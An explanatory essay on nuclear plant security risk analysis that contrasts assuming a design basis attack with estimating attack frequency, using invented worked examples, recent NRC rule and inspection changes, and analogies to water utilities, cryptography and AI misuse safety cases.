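# Assuming an attack instead of estimating how often attacks occur

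## How risk is calculated for accidents and for attacks

Operators of nuclear power plants analyse the risk of accidents and of deliberate attacks differently. For an accident, analysts estimate how often one is likely to begin, how likely it is to damage the plant, and how much harm the damage would do. For an attack, they usually skip the first estimate and assume that a group of attackers they have described will strike. They then assess whether the plant's guards, barriers and alarms would stop the group, and what would happen if they failed.

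Some risk analysts think security needs an estimate of how often attacks occur, even though it is difficult to make. Others would rather study how attackers choose their targets. The disagreement now also affects artificial intelligence (AI), because developers who want to show that misuse of their systems poses an acceptable risk must decide what to assume about how many people will attempt it.

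### Three questions

Nuclear analysts take their definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on this definition, answers three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. How bad would it be?

The answer takes the form of a table. Each row holds a scenario (s), its likelihood (p) and its consequence (x), and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

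R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

A row such as "pipe break" stands for a category, since pipes of many sizes can break in many ways. Kaplan and Garrick also allow a last row, with its own probability, for everything the analyst has failed to think of. They call the table without its likelihood column a hazard. The ocean is a hazard in this sense, and the risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner.

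Some people object to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 both come to $10,000, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Analysts still multiply because a single figure is convenient for comparing risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants in the United States, defined overall risk as the product of accident frequencies and consequences in its study of severe accidents at five plants. The formulas below also multiply the two, so they give an expected value, the average harm over a very large number of years or attempts.

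"Likelihood" can mean either a frequency or a probability. The American Nuclear Society's *A Risk-Informed Framework for Managing Nuclear Facility Security Risks* (2025), slides from a working group on plant security, defines a frequency as a rate of occurrence over time, such as 0.01 per year, and a probability as a number between 0 and 1 with no unit. For rare events the two are nearly equal. If attacks occur independently at an average of 0.01 per year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 0.00995. At an average of two per year, the probability is only about 0.86. The difference hardly matters for armed assaults on reactors, which are rare, but it matters a good deal for anything that people attempt often.

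Kaplan and Garrick also reserve "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and use "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst can therefore give a probability to an event that has never happened, although the number then describes the analyst's state of knowledge.

### The formula for accidents

The standard formula for the risk of an accident appears in Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. With the terms spelled out, it reads:

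Accident risk = frequency of the initiating event × probability of damage given that event × consequence

The initiating event is the first thing to go wrong, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Most such breaks would not cause serious damage, because valves close, pumps start and operators step in. The middle term is the conditional probability that enough of these responses fail for serious damage to follow, given that the pipe has broken.

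Suppose that a type of pipe break occurs once in a thousand years of operation, that one break in a hundred causes serious damage, and that the damage costs $10 billion. (These figures and those for the attack below are invented.) The risk is 0.001 per year × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100,000 per year.

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, supplies such numbers for a whole plant. Analysts list the possible accident sequences and multiply the frequency of each initiating event by the conditional probabilities of what follows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry, *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, bases its definition on the same three questions and gives the purpose as estimating risk numerically to show where a plant's design and operation are strong or weak.

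### The formula for attacks

Security analysts have a formula of the same shape. Caskey, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Foundations for Protecting Materials and Facilities from those with Malicious Intent*, take it from a textbook on physical protection by M. L. Garcia:

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

P_A is the probability of an attack within a stated period, usually a year. P_E, the protection effectiveness, is the probability that the security system defeats an attack once it has begun. Analysts calculate it from the probabilities of intercepting the attackers in time and then overpowering them. So 1 − P_E is the probability that the attackers succeed, and C is the consequence if they do.

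*Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) uses L_A, for likelihood, where Caskey and colleagues use P_A. It adds that for a power plant, the consequence usually means damage to the reactor core or a release of radioactive material.

The match with the accident formula is close, though not exact. A security analysis normally counts the attackers as successful once they have destroyed a target set, a combination of equipment whose loss together would lead to serious damage. Operators may still be able to save the reactor after that, for instance with portable pumps and generators, but the usual calculation leaves out this possibility. Yadav and colleagues simulated four attack scenarios, and in one of them, counting the portable equipment lowered the probability of core damage from about 0.33 to 0.04. A value of 1 − P_E can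 therefore overstate the probability of the harm that C describes.

### What happens when P_A is set to 1

P_A is the awkward term. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) describes the estimation of attack likelihood as "controversial at best", but notes that analysts can model what might follow once they postulate a cyberattack. Durán, Wyss and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, report that analysts often neglect the term because it is so uncertain, and compute a risk that is conditional on the attack. In the formula this amounts to setting P_A to 1:

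Conditional risk = (1 − P_E) × C

Analysts use P_A = 1 as a convention for taking the attempt as given, not as a forecast that the attack will come within the year. This removes the time period from the calculation, so the result is expected harm per attempted attack rather than the expected harm per year that the full formula gives. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this conditional risk lies somewhere between a hazard and a risk, because it includes the likelihood that an attack succeeds but not the likelihood that anyone attempts one.

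TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* points out that when the likelihood is per year and the consequence is in euros, their product, the risk, is in euros per year. Without the likelihood, the result is in euros alone.

Now suppose that the plant with the weak pipe also has a security system that defeats a specified armed assault nine times in ten, and that a successful assault would cause the same $10 billion of damage. The conditional risk is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion per attempted attack. The pipe break carries a risk of $100,000 per year. It is tempting to conclude that the attack is ten thousand times the greater risk, but the division means nothing, because one figure is an amount per attempt and the other an amount per year. To compare them, someone has to say how many attempts a year to expect:

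| Attack frequency | Yearly risk from the attack | Compared with the pipe break ($100,000 per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | $10 million | 100 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 years | $100,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 years | $1,000 | One hundredth as large |

The comparison could also leave out the accident's frequency. One pipe break has an expected loss of 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million, so an attempted attack is ten times as harmful as a break. That is a legitimate comparison between single events, but it doesn't show which kind of event will cost more over the life of the plant.

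The National Academies' *Security Risk Assessment* (2016), part of a study of American nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, describes two types of assessment. One expresses risk in terms of how often random events occur, while the other assumes a terrorist attack and assesses its consequences. It says that both can help identify which contributors to an outcome matter most.

### Which attack to assume

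A risk calculation that assumes an attack must specify what the attack is, and for nuclear plants the government provides a specification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the term as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system is designed to protect against. The public version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, includes trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives, are willing to die, may come in several groups through several entrances, and have help from inside the plant. It also includes cyberattacks and vehicle bombs on land and water. It does not specify the number of attackers or how often attacks occur.

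In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed revised security rules. Under *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), reactors would no longer need a fixed minimum of ten armed responders, but they would still have to protect against threats up to and including the design basis threat of sabotage. According to the American Nuclear Society slides, current practice rests on an "implicit assumption" that this threat will occur.

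### Pipes and attackers

Pipe breaks and attacks are both rare, but analysts estimate the frequency of pipe breaks and are reluctant to do the same for attacks, because an attacker can choose when to act. A pipe breaks because of corrosion, vibration or a flaw in the metal, and it is no more likely to break when the backup pump is out of service. An attacker can find out that the pump is out of service and attack that night.

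Attackers can adapt to what they observe. Caskey and colleagues recount that during the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, the gunmen in the Taj Mahal Palace hotel used live media reports to change their tactics.

Attackers may also choose a combination of failures that would hardly ever happen by chance. In the attack that Yadav and colleagues simulated on a hypothetical plant, the attackers cut off the power supply by blowing up an unguarded pylon outside the site, while an armed group attacks the emergency diesel generators and the turbine-driven pumps that could cool the reactor without the generators. If each of these three losses had an independent one in a hundred chance of happening by accident, the chance of all three happening together would be one in a million. An attacker who knows the plant targets all three because together they keep the reactor cool.

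Attackers also adapt to the defence. Stronger security may deter them, or it may lead them to switch to another target or method, which analysts call threat shifting. P_A may therefore depend on the other two terms in the risk formula, whereas the frequency of a pipe break does not depend on how well the plant would cope with one. Wyss lists what an estimate of P_A has to take into account. A group must exist during the period and want the result the attack would bring. It must find a weakness it can use and obtain the weapons, skills and information to use it. It must accept the costs and the odds of failure. Finally, it must judge this to be the best opportunity it knows of, at this plant or anywhere else.

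### Three positions, and a question about AI

Current regulation deals with this difficulty by assuming a defined attack and requiring the plant to be able to defeat it. The American Nuclear Society's working group wants analysts to also estimate attack frequency and state the uncertainty, so that security can have the kind of risk assessment that reactor safety already has. Wyss proposes that analysts examine the attacker's choice of target by comparing how difficult each possible attack would be and how much harm it would do. He quotes Anthony Cox, a former editor of the journal *Risk Analysis*, as saying that attack likelihood should be "an output from a security risk analysis, not an input to it."

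The question about AI arises in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Nuclear energy, aviation and the railways already use them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, in which a developer argues that an AI system is not capable enough to add an unacceptable risk. The argument starts from specified combinations of attacker, method and target, such as a person without technical expertise who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

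Like a design basis threat, such a scenario describes who attacks and how. A developer could assume the misuse attempt, meaning a sustained effort by a person or group to cause serious harm with the system's help, and argue only about what would result. The nuclear debate may help to answer whether that argument can show the risk to be acceptable, or whether the developer must also say how many attempts to expect.

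## The case for assuming the attack

Assuming an attack lets analysts judge how well a plant would cope with one, though not how great the yearly risk is. For the people who design and inspect the plant's defences, knowing how well it would cope may be more useful. An engineer can measure how long a door resists cutting tools, and a guard captain can time the run from the guardroom to the pumps, without knowing whether anyone will ever attack.

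### From the assumed attack to P_E

The analysis starts from the design basis threat, which the regulator has already chosen. The regulator may have considered how likely different attacks are, but the analyst takes the threat as given.

The next step is to list the target sets. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so a plant has several ways to cool the core. In an imaginary plant, either of two pumps can do the cooling, and either of two power supplies can run both pumps. Destroying one pump would not stop the cooling, because the other would take over. Attackers would have to destroy both pumps or both power supplies, so these two pairs are the plant's target sets. Defenders can keep the core cool by protecting just one pump and one power supply.

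The analyst then compares the attackers' progress with that of the guards. Yadav and colleagues describe a common tool for this, the adversary sequence diagram, which represents the site as a series of areas separated by barriers. For each barrier, the analyst enters the probability that the attackers set off an alarm there and the time they need to get through. These times add up to a timeline of the attack. The guards' timeline includes the time it takes to notice the alarm, check that it is real, send a response force and reach the attackers.

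Only an early alarm helps. Suppose that the guards need five minutes from the alarm to interception, and that the attackers take the following route (all the figures are invented):

| Barrier | Probability of an alarm | Time the attackers still need after it | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.5 | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Building entrance | 0.6 | 8 minutes | Yes |
| Inner door | 0.5 | 6 minutes | Yes |
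| Door to the target | 0.9 | 2 minutes | No |

An alarm at the last door would come three minutes too late, so the analyst leaves it out. The attackers avoid timely detection only if they slip past all of the other three barriers. The probability of interruption, P_I, is one minus the chance of that:

P_I = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9

Counting the last door as well would have raised the figure to 0.99 without making the guards any faster.

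Interruption means only that the guards arrive in time to fight. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the probability that they then stop the attackers. Analysts estimate it with computer simulations of the fight, the results of exercises and expert judgement. If it is 0.8, then:

P_E = P_I × P_N = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The assumed attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.28. The guards arrive too late with probability 0.10, and arrive in time but lose with probability 0.18. A manager can already see from this that perfect alarms would lower the attackers' chance of success only to 0.20, while guards who never lost a fight would lower it to 0.10.

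The analyst repeats the calculation for other routes and target sets. Attackers who have studied the plant will look for the weakest point, so the lowest P_E matters most.

Yadav and colleagues consider the method conservative, partly because analysts usually enter cautious values for detection. But the formula treats the alarms as independent, which can make the defence look better than it is. Suppose one attack in ten coincides with a fault that silences all three useful alarms. P_I then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the attackers' chance of success rises from 0.28 to about 0.35.

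P_N is harder to estimate because it depends on how people behave under fire. In *Human Reliability Assessment for Physical Security*, Rownak, Olatubosun and colleagues (2022) reviewed the methods that nuclear analysts use to estimate human error. One method starts from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action, then adjusts both for stress, training, available time and other conditions. Its developers had equipment failures in mind. In an armed attack, guards and operators may freeze or flee, and Rownak and colleagues conclude that analysts should not apply the existing methods directly. If analysts can only narrow P_N to between 0.6 and 0.9, then P_E lies between 0.54 and 0.81, and the attackers' chance of success lies between 0.19 and 0.46.

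### After the attackers destroy a target set

Once the attackers are no longer a threat, operators may still be able to save the core with portable equipment. If operators in the worked example succeeded half the time, the probability of core damage per attempted attack would be 0.14 instead of 0.28. Analysts can then estimate how much radioactive material would escape from the building around the reactor, where the wind would carry it and what dose people would receive.

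Including the plant's response in the analysis can change which attack ranks as most dangerous. In the simulations by Yadav and colleagues, portable equipment helped most in the scenario that had looked most dangerous from the target sets alone. In another scenario it lowered the probability of core damage only from 0.18 to 0.13, and that scenario became the most dangerous of the four.

The security rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in June 2026 would make this step more important. A plant must now prevent significant core damage and the sabotage of spent fuel. Under the new objective, it would have to prevent any release of radioactive material that would expose people near the site to more than set doses. Existing reactors could still meet this objective by preventing core damage.

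Owners who choose the new approach would look for "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy it, the plant could not compensate for the loss before a release, and the release would then inevitably exceed the limit. Some new reactor designs may have no achievable target set. An owner who could demonstrate that without relying on guards, alarms or operators would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule, though not from separate rules such as those on cybersecurity. The demonstration needs neither an attack frequency nor a P_E, because it assumes the attackers destroy everything they can and considers only the consequences.

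Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks the new objective is too lax. He argues in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that it would accept attacks with worse results than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defends the proposal in Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) as focusing on credible risks without compromising security. "Credible" suggests a view of what is likely, but Lyman objects to how much harm a successful attack may do, and estimating how often attacks occur would not address that concern.

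### Testing the estimate with mock attacks

P_E is only a calculated value until someone tests it by trying to get in. In a force-on-force exercise, a trained team plays the design basis threat and tries to reach a target set while the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and controllers oversee the parts of an attack that nobody can carry out for real.

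Congress made these exercises compulsory in 2005. King (2026) describes the legal requirements in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper from the NRC's executive director for operations to its commissioners. The NRC must evaluate each plant's security at least once every three years, with exercises that simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and must limit any conflict of interest that could influence the result.

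Lyman (2026) recounts in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998 the NRC had staged mock attacks on 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, nearly half, the guards failed to stop the attackers from reaching their objective, whatever the owners had believed about their P_E and even though they had strengthened security beforehand. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the agency shut it down for a time that summer.

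Recent results are much better. Inspectors rated 30 of the 33 exercises in the NRC's 2025 figures effective and none indeterminate. If each exercise had been an independent trial with the same chance of success, this result would fit a true success rate from about 76 to 98 percent.

The evidence about any single plant is much weaker. A plant with a P_E of 0.72 passes 72 percent of force-on-force exercises and one with a P_E of 0.95 passes 95 percent, so a single pass raises the odds that a plant is the better kind by a factor of only about 1.3. The exercises also differ a lot from real attacks, because the guards know an exercise is coming and the attackers pause when a controller calls a time-out. They are good at exposing a serious weakness, such as a guard post with no view of the attackers' route, but they cannot confirm that P_E is 0.72 rather than 0.85.

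### The vote of April 2026

On 3 April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to phase out the exercises that the agency itself runs. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memorandum that passed the decision to the staff, the NRC will keep running exercises until the present three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, plant owners will run them, and NRC inspectors will observe one at each plant in each cycle. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

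The vote was part of a wider reduction in security inspections. In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC promises to keep the goals of inspection while using about half the resources, and to keep its power to review and approve exercise scenarios. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, says in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the agency will still choose the target within the plant. He expects owners to make the scenarios more realistic because they know their buildings better than the NRC does.

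Lyman expects the opposite. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and argues that letting managers test their own plants creates a conflict of interest that violates the law. The legal claim is open to dispute, since the law lets the Commission decide what it must do about conflicts of interest. The practical worry is harder to dismiss, because King himself lists among the drawbacks that owners' scenarios may vary in quality and that people may doubt the independence of a test whose subject helped design it.

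Three other changes affect how much anyone can learn about P_E. Inspectors will stop labelling exercises effective, ineffective or indeterminate. King argues that the labels led both sides to think about winning, caused disputes over scenarios and sometimes penalised plants for artificial features of the exercise. But he notes that the annual report to Congress will need a new format, because inspectors will no longer make formal findings about outcomes. Figures such as 30 out of 33 will then be unavailable.

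There are also fewer exercises than the staff wanted. King had asked for two in each inspection, arguing that one may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack. The commissioners kept the number at one.

Finally, the staff plans to cap the complexity of the scenarios. The industry is developing a scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat the mock attackers may use at once. King wants to concentrate on the most probable features, so this step also involves some judgement of likelihood. He concedes that people may conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat. If the mock attackers are weaker than those in the design basis threat, a plant's record against them will overstate its P_E.

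The proposed security rules would go further. Each member of a shift would have to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year, and tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Every plant would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that the plants' training programmes are mature enough to need fewer exercises and drills.

Public comment on these security rules closed on 27 July 2026. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had just completed its first major change to reactor regulations under President Trump's 2025 order to overhaul the agency. That change concerned licensing, so the security rules were still only proposed.

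Doubt about a plant's guards matters more to a regulator who assumes the attack than to one who also estimates its frequency. A regulator who believes attacks are extremely rare can tolerate some doubt, but without an estimate of frequency, the risk has to be judged from the plant's defences and the consequences of an attack alone.

### Why analysts leave out the frequency

Defenders of assuming the attack can cite Norman Rasmussen, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer who led the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Although he had good reason to extend the method to deliberate acts, he concluded in 1976 that it could not put a number on the risk of theft or sabotage.

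The NRC took the same position ten years later. Its 1986 policy statement on safety goals set numerical targets for the risk that reactor accidents pose to people living nearby, but the commissioners excluded sabotage because they saw no basis for measuring its risk. In the same passage they called that risk very low and promised to keep it low, so they evidently had some view of its size but were unwilling to use it in a calculation.

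The historical record is little help in estimating how often attacks occur. Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 4,000 years without an armed assault. If assaults came at random, as pipe breaks do, an analyst could be 95 percent confident that they happen less often than once in about 1,300 reactor-years. But a single group that decides to attack nuclear plants raises the rate for all of them at once, and 4,000 years without an assault are weak evidence about whether such a group has recently formed.

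Attackers' beliefs can matter as much as their abilities. Lyman recounts, from the 9/11 Commission's report, that al Qaeda operatives considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target in 2001. They decided against it partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was protected. It is hard to see how a risk analyst could have discovered that a few people held this mistaken belief.

The September 2001 attacks show a weakness in the practice of assuming an attack. Before then, the main concerns at nuclear plants were vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults. An analyst could have calculated P_E perfectly for each of them and learned nothing about a hijacked airliner.

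Another reason to assume the attack is that owners have a strong financial interest in any argument for smaller security forces. Yadav and colleagues report that these forces make up nearly 20 percent of the workforce at several plants. In the earlier example of an armed assault, changing only the attack frequency moved the yearly risk from $10 million to $1,000. The first figure would justify paying for a substantial guard force and the second for almost nothing, and no test at the plant could show which was right. A dispute about P_E is easier to settle, at least partly, because a mock attack team can test it.

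The division of responsibility between a plant and the government also supports assuming the attack. A plant's owner can hire guards, build walls and store portable pumps, but has little influence over whether a terrorist group forms or whether the police break it up, and seldom sees intelligence about either. It seems reasonable to hold owners to a standard they can meet by their own efforts. The argument is weaker for the government, which has to divide its money between intelligence and inspections.

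### Advice that also casts doubt on P_E

The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) appears to support assuming the attack. Congress had asked the council, the research arm of the National Academies, whether probabilistic risk assessment and similar methods could help protect the US nuclear weapons complex, the sites that hold weapons and the material to make them. The council's committee advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security there "at this time".

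Besides the difficulty of estimating attack frequency, the committee found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies that attackers might use, or for the "probabilities of success associated with them". The attackers' probability of success is 1 − P_E, which remains in the calculation when P_A is set to 1. Anyone who cites the committee against estimating P_A must therefore explain why its doubts do not apply equally to 1 − P_E.

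P_E always measures protection against a particular strategy. Suppose analysts study five ways of attacking a plant, and the lowest P_E among them is 0.72. If the attackers devise a sixth way, against which P_E is 0.4, their chance of success is 0.6 rather than 0.28. Even if every estimate is accurate, the lowest P_E the analysts find is only an upper limit on the plant's protection against attackers who choose their best strategy. Better data on alarms and guards would not correct this error, because it comes from an incomplete list of attacks.

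The committee also worried about how defences depend on one another, as in the example of the fault that silences three alarms. It advised the complex to study each site's security as a whole and to invent a much wider range of attack scenarios, taking into account the attackers' goals and view of the site. For both tasks it recommended some techniques from probabilistic risk assessment, including methods for analysing how systems fail. So the committee did not reject structured analysis of security, but in the National Research Council's executive summary it objected to the idea that measuring the risk more precisely would show how to balance security against its costs.

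Some of this may not apply to power plants. The committee was writing about nuclear weapons, which attackers might want to steal as well as sabotage, and it described the threat that the sites must defend against as formidable. A power plant has a fixed design basis threat, and engineers can work out a list of its target sets from its drawings. That narrows the range of attack strategies, though hardly enough for anyone to list them all.

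A defender of the practice can reply that P_E is uncertain too, but less so than P_A. Inspectors can test a sensor every week and time a response force every month, and a mock attack team may find the sixth strategy before real attackers do. Nobody can run a comparable test on the number of groups that will attack next year. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason for treating the two numbers differently. It supports using P_E to find and repair weaknesses in a plant's defences, but gives much less support to reporting P_E to two decimal places.

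### Water systems

Water utilities in the United States have used similar reasoning. After September 2001, Congress required all but the smallest to assess their vulnerability to deliberate attack, and Sandia National Laboratories adapted its security method for them, keeping the same risk formula. The water industry's J100 standard for risk assessment allows an analyst to set the likelihood of a malicious act to 1 and report the risk conditional on that act. It also allows the analyst to estimate the likelihood, and the Environmental Protection Agency has published default values as a starting point.

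The method leads to different decisions here because, while a reactor has armed guards on site, many pumping stations and storage tanks have no staff at all. If the police need 20 minutes to arrive and an intruder needs five to do the damage, P_I and P_E are both zero, however good the alarm is. The utility can then lower its conditional risk either by adding barriers that delay an intruder for more than 20 minutes or by reducing the consequence, for instance with spare pumps, reserve storage or a connection to a neighbouring system. It can identify these options without knowing how often intruders come.

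### Cryptography

Cryptographers routinely assume an attack. To prove that a scheme is secure, they define an adversary by what it can do, such as how long it can compute and how many messages it can see. They also define what counts as success, such as forging a message that the recipient accepts. They then prove an upper limit on the probability that any such adversary succeeds, without estimating how likely an attack is.

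Take a system that attaches a secret 128-bit tag to each message so that the recipient can check who sent it. In the ideal case, an adversary can do no better than guess. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tags, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an adversary who makes q guesses succeeds with a probability of at most:

q ÷ 2¹²⁸

With a billion billion guesses, the limit is about 3 in 10²¹. It rises with every guess, but the designer can choose a q larger than anyone could plausibly reach and check that the limit is still negligible, without forecasting the actual number of guesses. A nuclear plant has no such margin. If P_E is 0.72 against each of two independent assaults, the probability that at least one succeeds is already 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48.

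The proof also applies to every adversary within the stated limits, including those who use strategies that nobody has thought of, whereas P_E applies only to attacks that someone has analysed. The committee on the nuclear weapons complex found this wider coverage missing. The proof can provide it because the adversary's options have an exact mathematical description. Nobody has such a description of everything that a group of armed people might do at a power station.

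Cryptographic proofs have their own gaps. Most practical schemes rely on some mathematical problem being hard, and the proof shows only that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve the problem. If somebody finds a fast solution, the proof's guarantee no longer holds. A proof also doesn't cover an adversary who does something the definition leaves out, such as bribing an employee for the key or measuring how much power a chip uses while it computes.

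## The case for estimating attack frequency

Unlike a cryptographer, the owner of a nuclear plant cannot make an attacker's chance of success negligible, and must divide a limited budget between security and safety, such as between guards and pumps. In 2021 physical security was still among the highest operating and maintenance costs at American nuclear plants, according to Osborn and Groth's *Special issue on Nuclear Physical Security Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*. Judging whether that is the right amount to spend requires comparing the risk from attacks with the risk from accidents, and that comparison needs an attack frequency.

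### Spending decisions imply a frequency

At the plant in the earlier examples, a pipe break carries a risk of $100,000 per year and an armed assault carries a conditional risk of $1 billion per attempt. Suppose the owner can afford only one of two improvements, which have the same price. A better backup pump would halve the risk from the pipe break, saving $50,000 a year. More guards would raise P_E from 0.9 to 0.95, saving $500 million per attempted assault. The guards are the better purchase only if assaults are attempted more than once in 10,000 years on average. An owner who buys the pump but refuses to discuss attack frequency is still acting as though assaults are rarer than that.

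The law requires the plant to defeat the design basis threat, so the owner might answer that nobody had to make a forecast. But in that case the regulator made the trade, by requiring more guards and no extra pump. Either choice shows only whether the decision maker acted as if the frequency of attack was above or below one in 10,000, and only if the aim was to reduce expected losses. Still, if a decision depends on an assumption about frequency, there is a good case for writing the assumption down where others can challenge it.

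The operations researcher Edieal Pinker, in a 2005 paper on terror warnings, called weighing the costs and benefits of defence without a likelihood or frequency of attack "a meaningless exercise" (excerpted in Baxter, Booker and Scouras, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2024). Durán and colleagues likewise report that P_E against the design basis threat performs poorly in cost-benefit analysis.

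Assuming the attack can also put threats in the wrong order, because it makes them all look equally certain. Suppose an employee who tries to sabotage the turbine succeeds half the time and causes $200 million of damage. The conditional risk is $100 million, a tenth of the figure for the armed assault. But if employees attempt such sabotage once in 5,000 years and armed assaults occur once in 100,000, the yearly risk is $20,000 from sabotage and $10,000 from assault, so the employee is the greater danger.

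Without an estimate of attack frequency, it is also hard to say when a plant has enough security. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, criticize a "ratcheting effect" in American rules: an owner who voluntarily improves security must then maintain the higher level, so owners hesitate to improve anything. They propose a minimum P_E against the design basis threat, which would let owners change their defences as long as they stayed above it. That might well remove the ratcheting effect. But somebody would still have to choose between a minimum of 0.8 and one of 0.95, and they couldn't determine which is enough by measuring guards or alarms.

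### The workshop of November 2020

The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society for people who guard and account for nuclear material, held a workshop from 9 to 11 November 2020 on whether anyone could put a credible number on P_A. About 150 people from five continents attended online. According to *INMM Workshop On The Quantification Of The Likelihood Of Attack*, by Rivers, Lintereur and Durbin, the workshop arose from the work of a joint committee of the American Nuclear Society and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which was writing guidance on using risk methods in security. The people involved found that they could not compare security with safety unless they had a frequency for attacks to set beside those for accidents.

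One panel discussed the benefits of estimating attack frequency, chiefly for deciding how much security is enough and how to divide budgets. Another cautioned that attacks are rare and not random, that attackers adapt, and that the past may be a poor guide. Rivers and colleagues also record the complaint that the existing practice of using conditional risk makes security specialists appear to believe that an attack is certain.

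Workshop participants generally agreed that quantification is possible, though some doubted that such an uncertain number would be useful and others worried about how people might misuse it. Even Wyss, who opposes using P_A for long-term decisions, agrees that analysts can always turn what they know into a number. He doubts that the number would improve many decisions, and participants reached no agreement on that harder question.

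The organisers planned smaller workshops to develop two or three candidate methods, one of which a working group would then refine. Progress has been slow. Nuclear News' *ANS hosts webinar on a risk-informed framework for nuclear security risks* (2025) reports that the joint committee's security working group released a white paper in early 2025. Tim Sande, an engineer in the group, said its aim was to compare the risks from accidents, physical attacks and cyberattacks "apples-to-apples". In his slides for the American Nuclear Society in June 2025, he listed guidance on attack likelihood as work in progress and conceded that methods for estimating attack frequencies did not yet exist. The proposal by Pickrell and colleagues followed two months later and still measured protection against an assumed attack.

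Part of the obstacle is institutional. *Risk Informing Security At The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Rivers, 2021) reports that the NRC questioned what it would gain from a general framework for security risk, while the industry feared that the framework would lead to a compulsory probabilistic risk assessment for security.

Sande compares present doubts about estimating attack frequency with early doubts about reactor safety. A 1957 government study mentioned a view that the probability of a catastrophic accident was unknowable. Engineers estimated it anyway, and the accident at Three Mile Island bore out a major conclusion of the Reactor Safety Study, that small pipe breaks can matter more than large ones. The comparison is encouraging, but safety engineers had the advantage that they could calculate the frequency of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which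 fail often enough to count. Huning and Harrison (2021), in *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, note this difference and think it unlikely that attack frequencies will ever be certain enough to replace the design basis threat.

### Counting past attacks

The simplest method is to count attacks and divide by the time in which they could have occurred. For armed assaults by terrorist groups on operating power reactors, the public record appears to contain none, so the count can give only an upper bound. If attacks come independently at a constant rate λ per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

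e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ N ≈ 3 ÷ N

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the bound is 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.00015 attacks per reactor-year. This is about one attack per 6,700 reactor-years.

With a little over 400 reactors operating worldwide, that rate would mean an attack somewhere about every 16 years, even though it sounds reassuring for a single reactor. A record with no attacks cannot rule out that rate, and it is equally consistent with a rate of one in a million.

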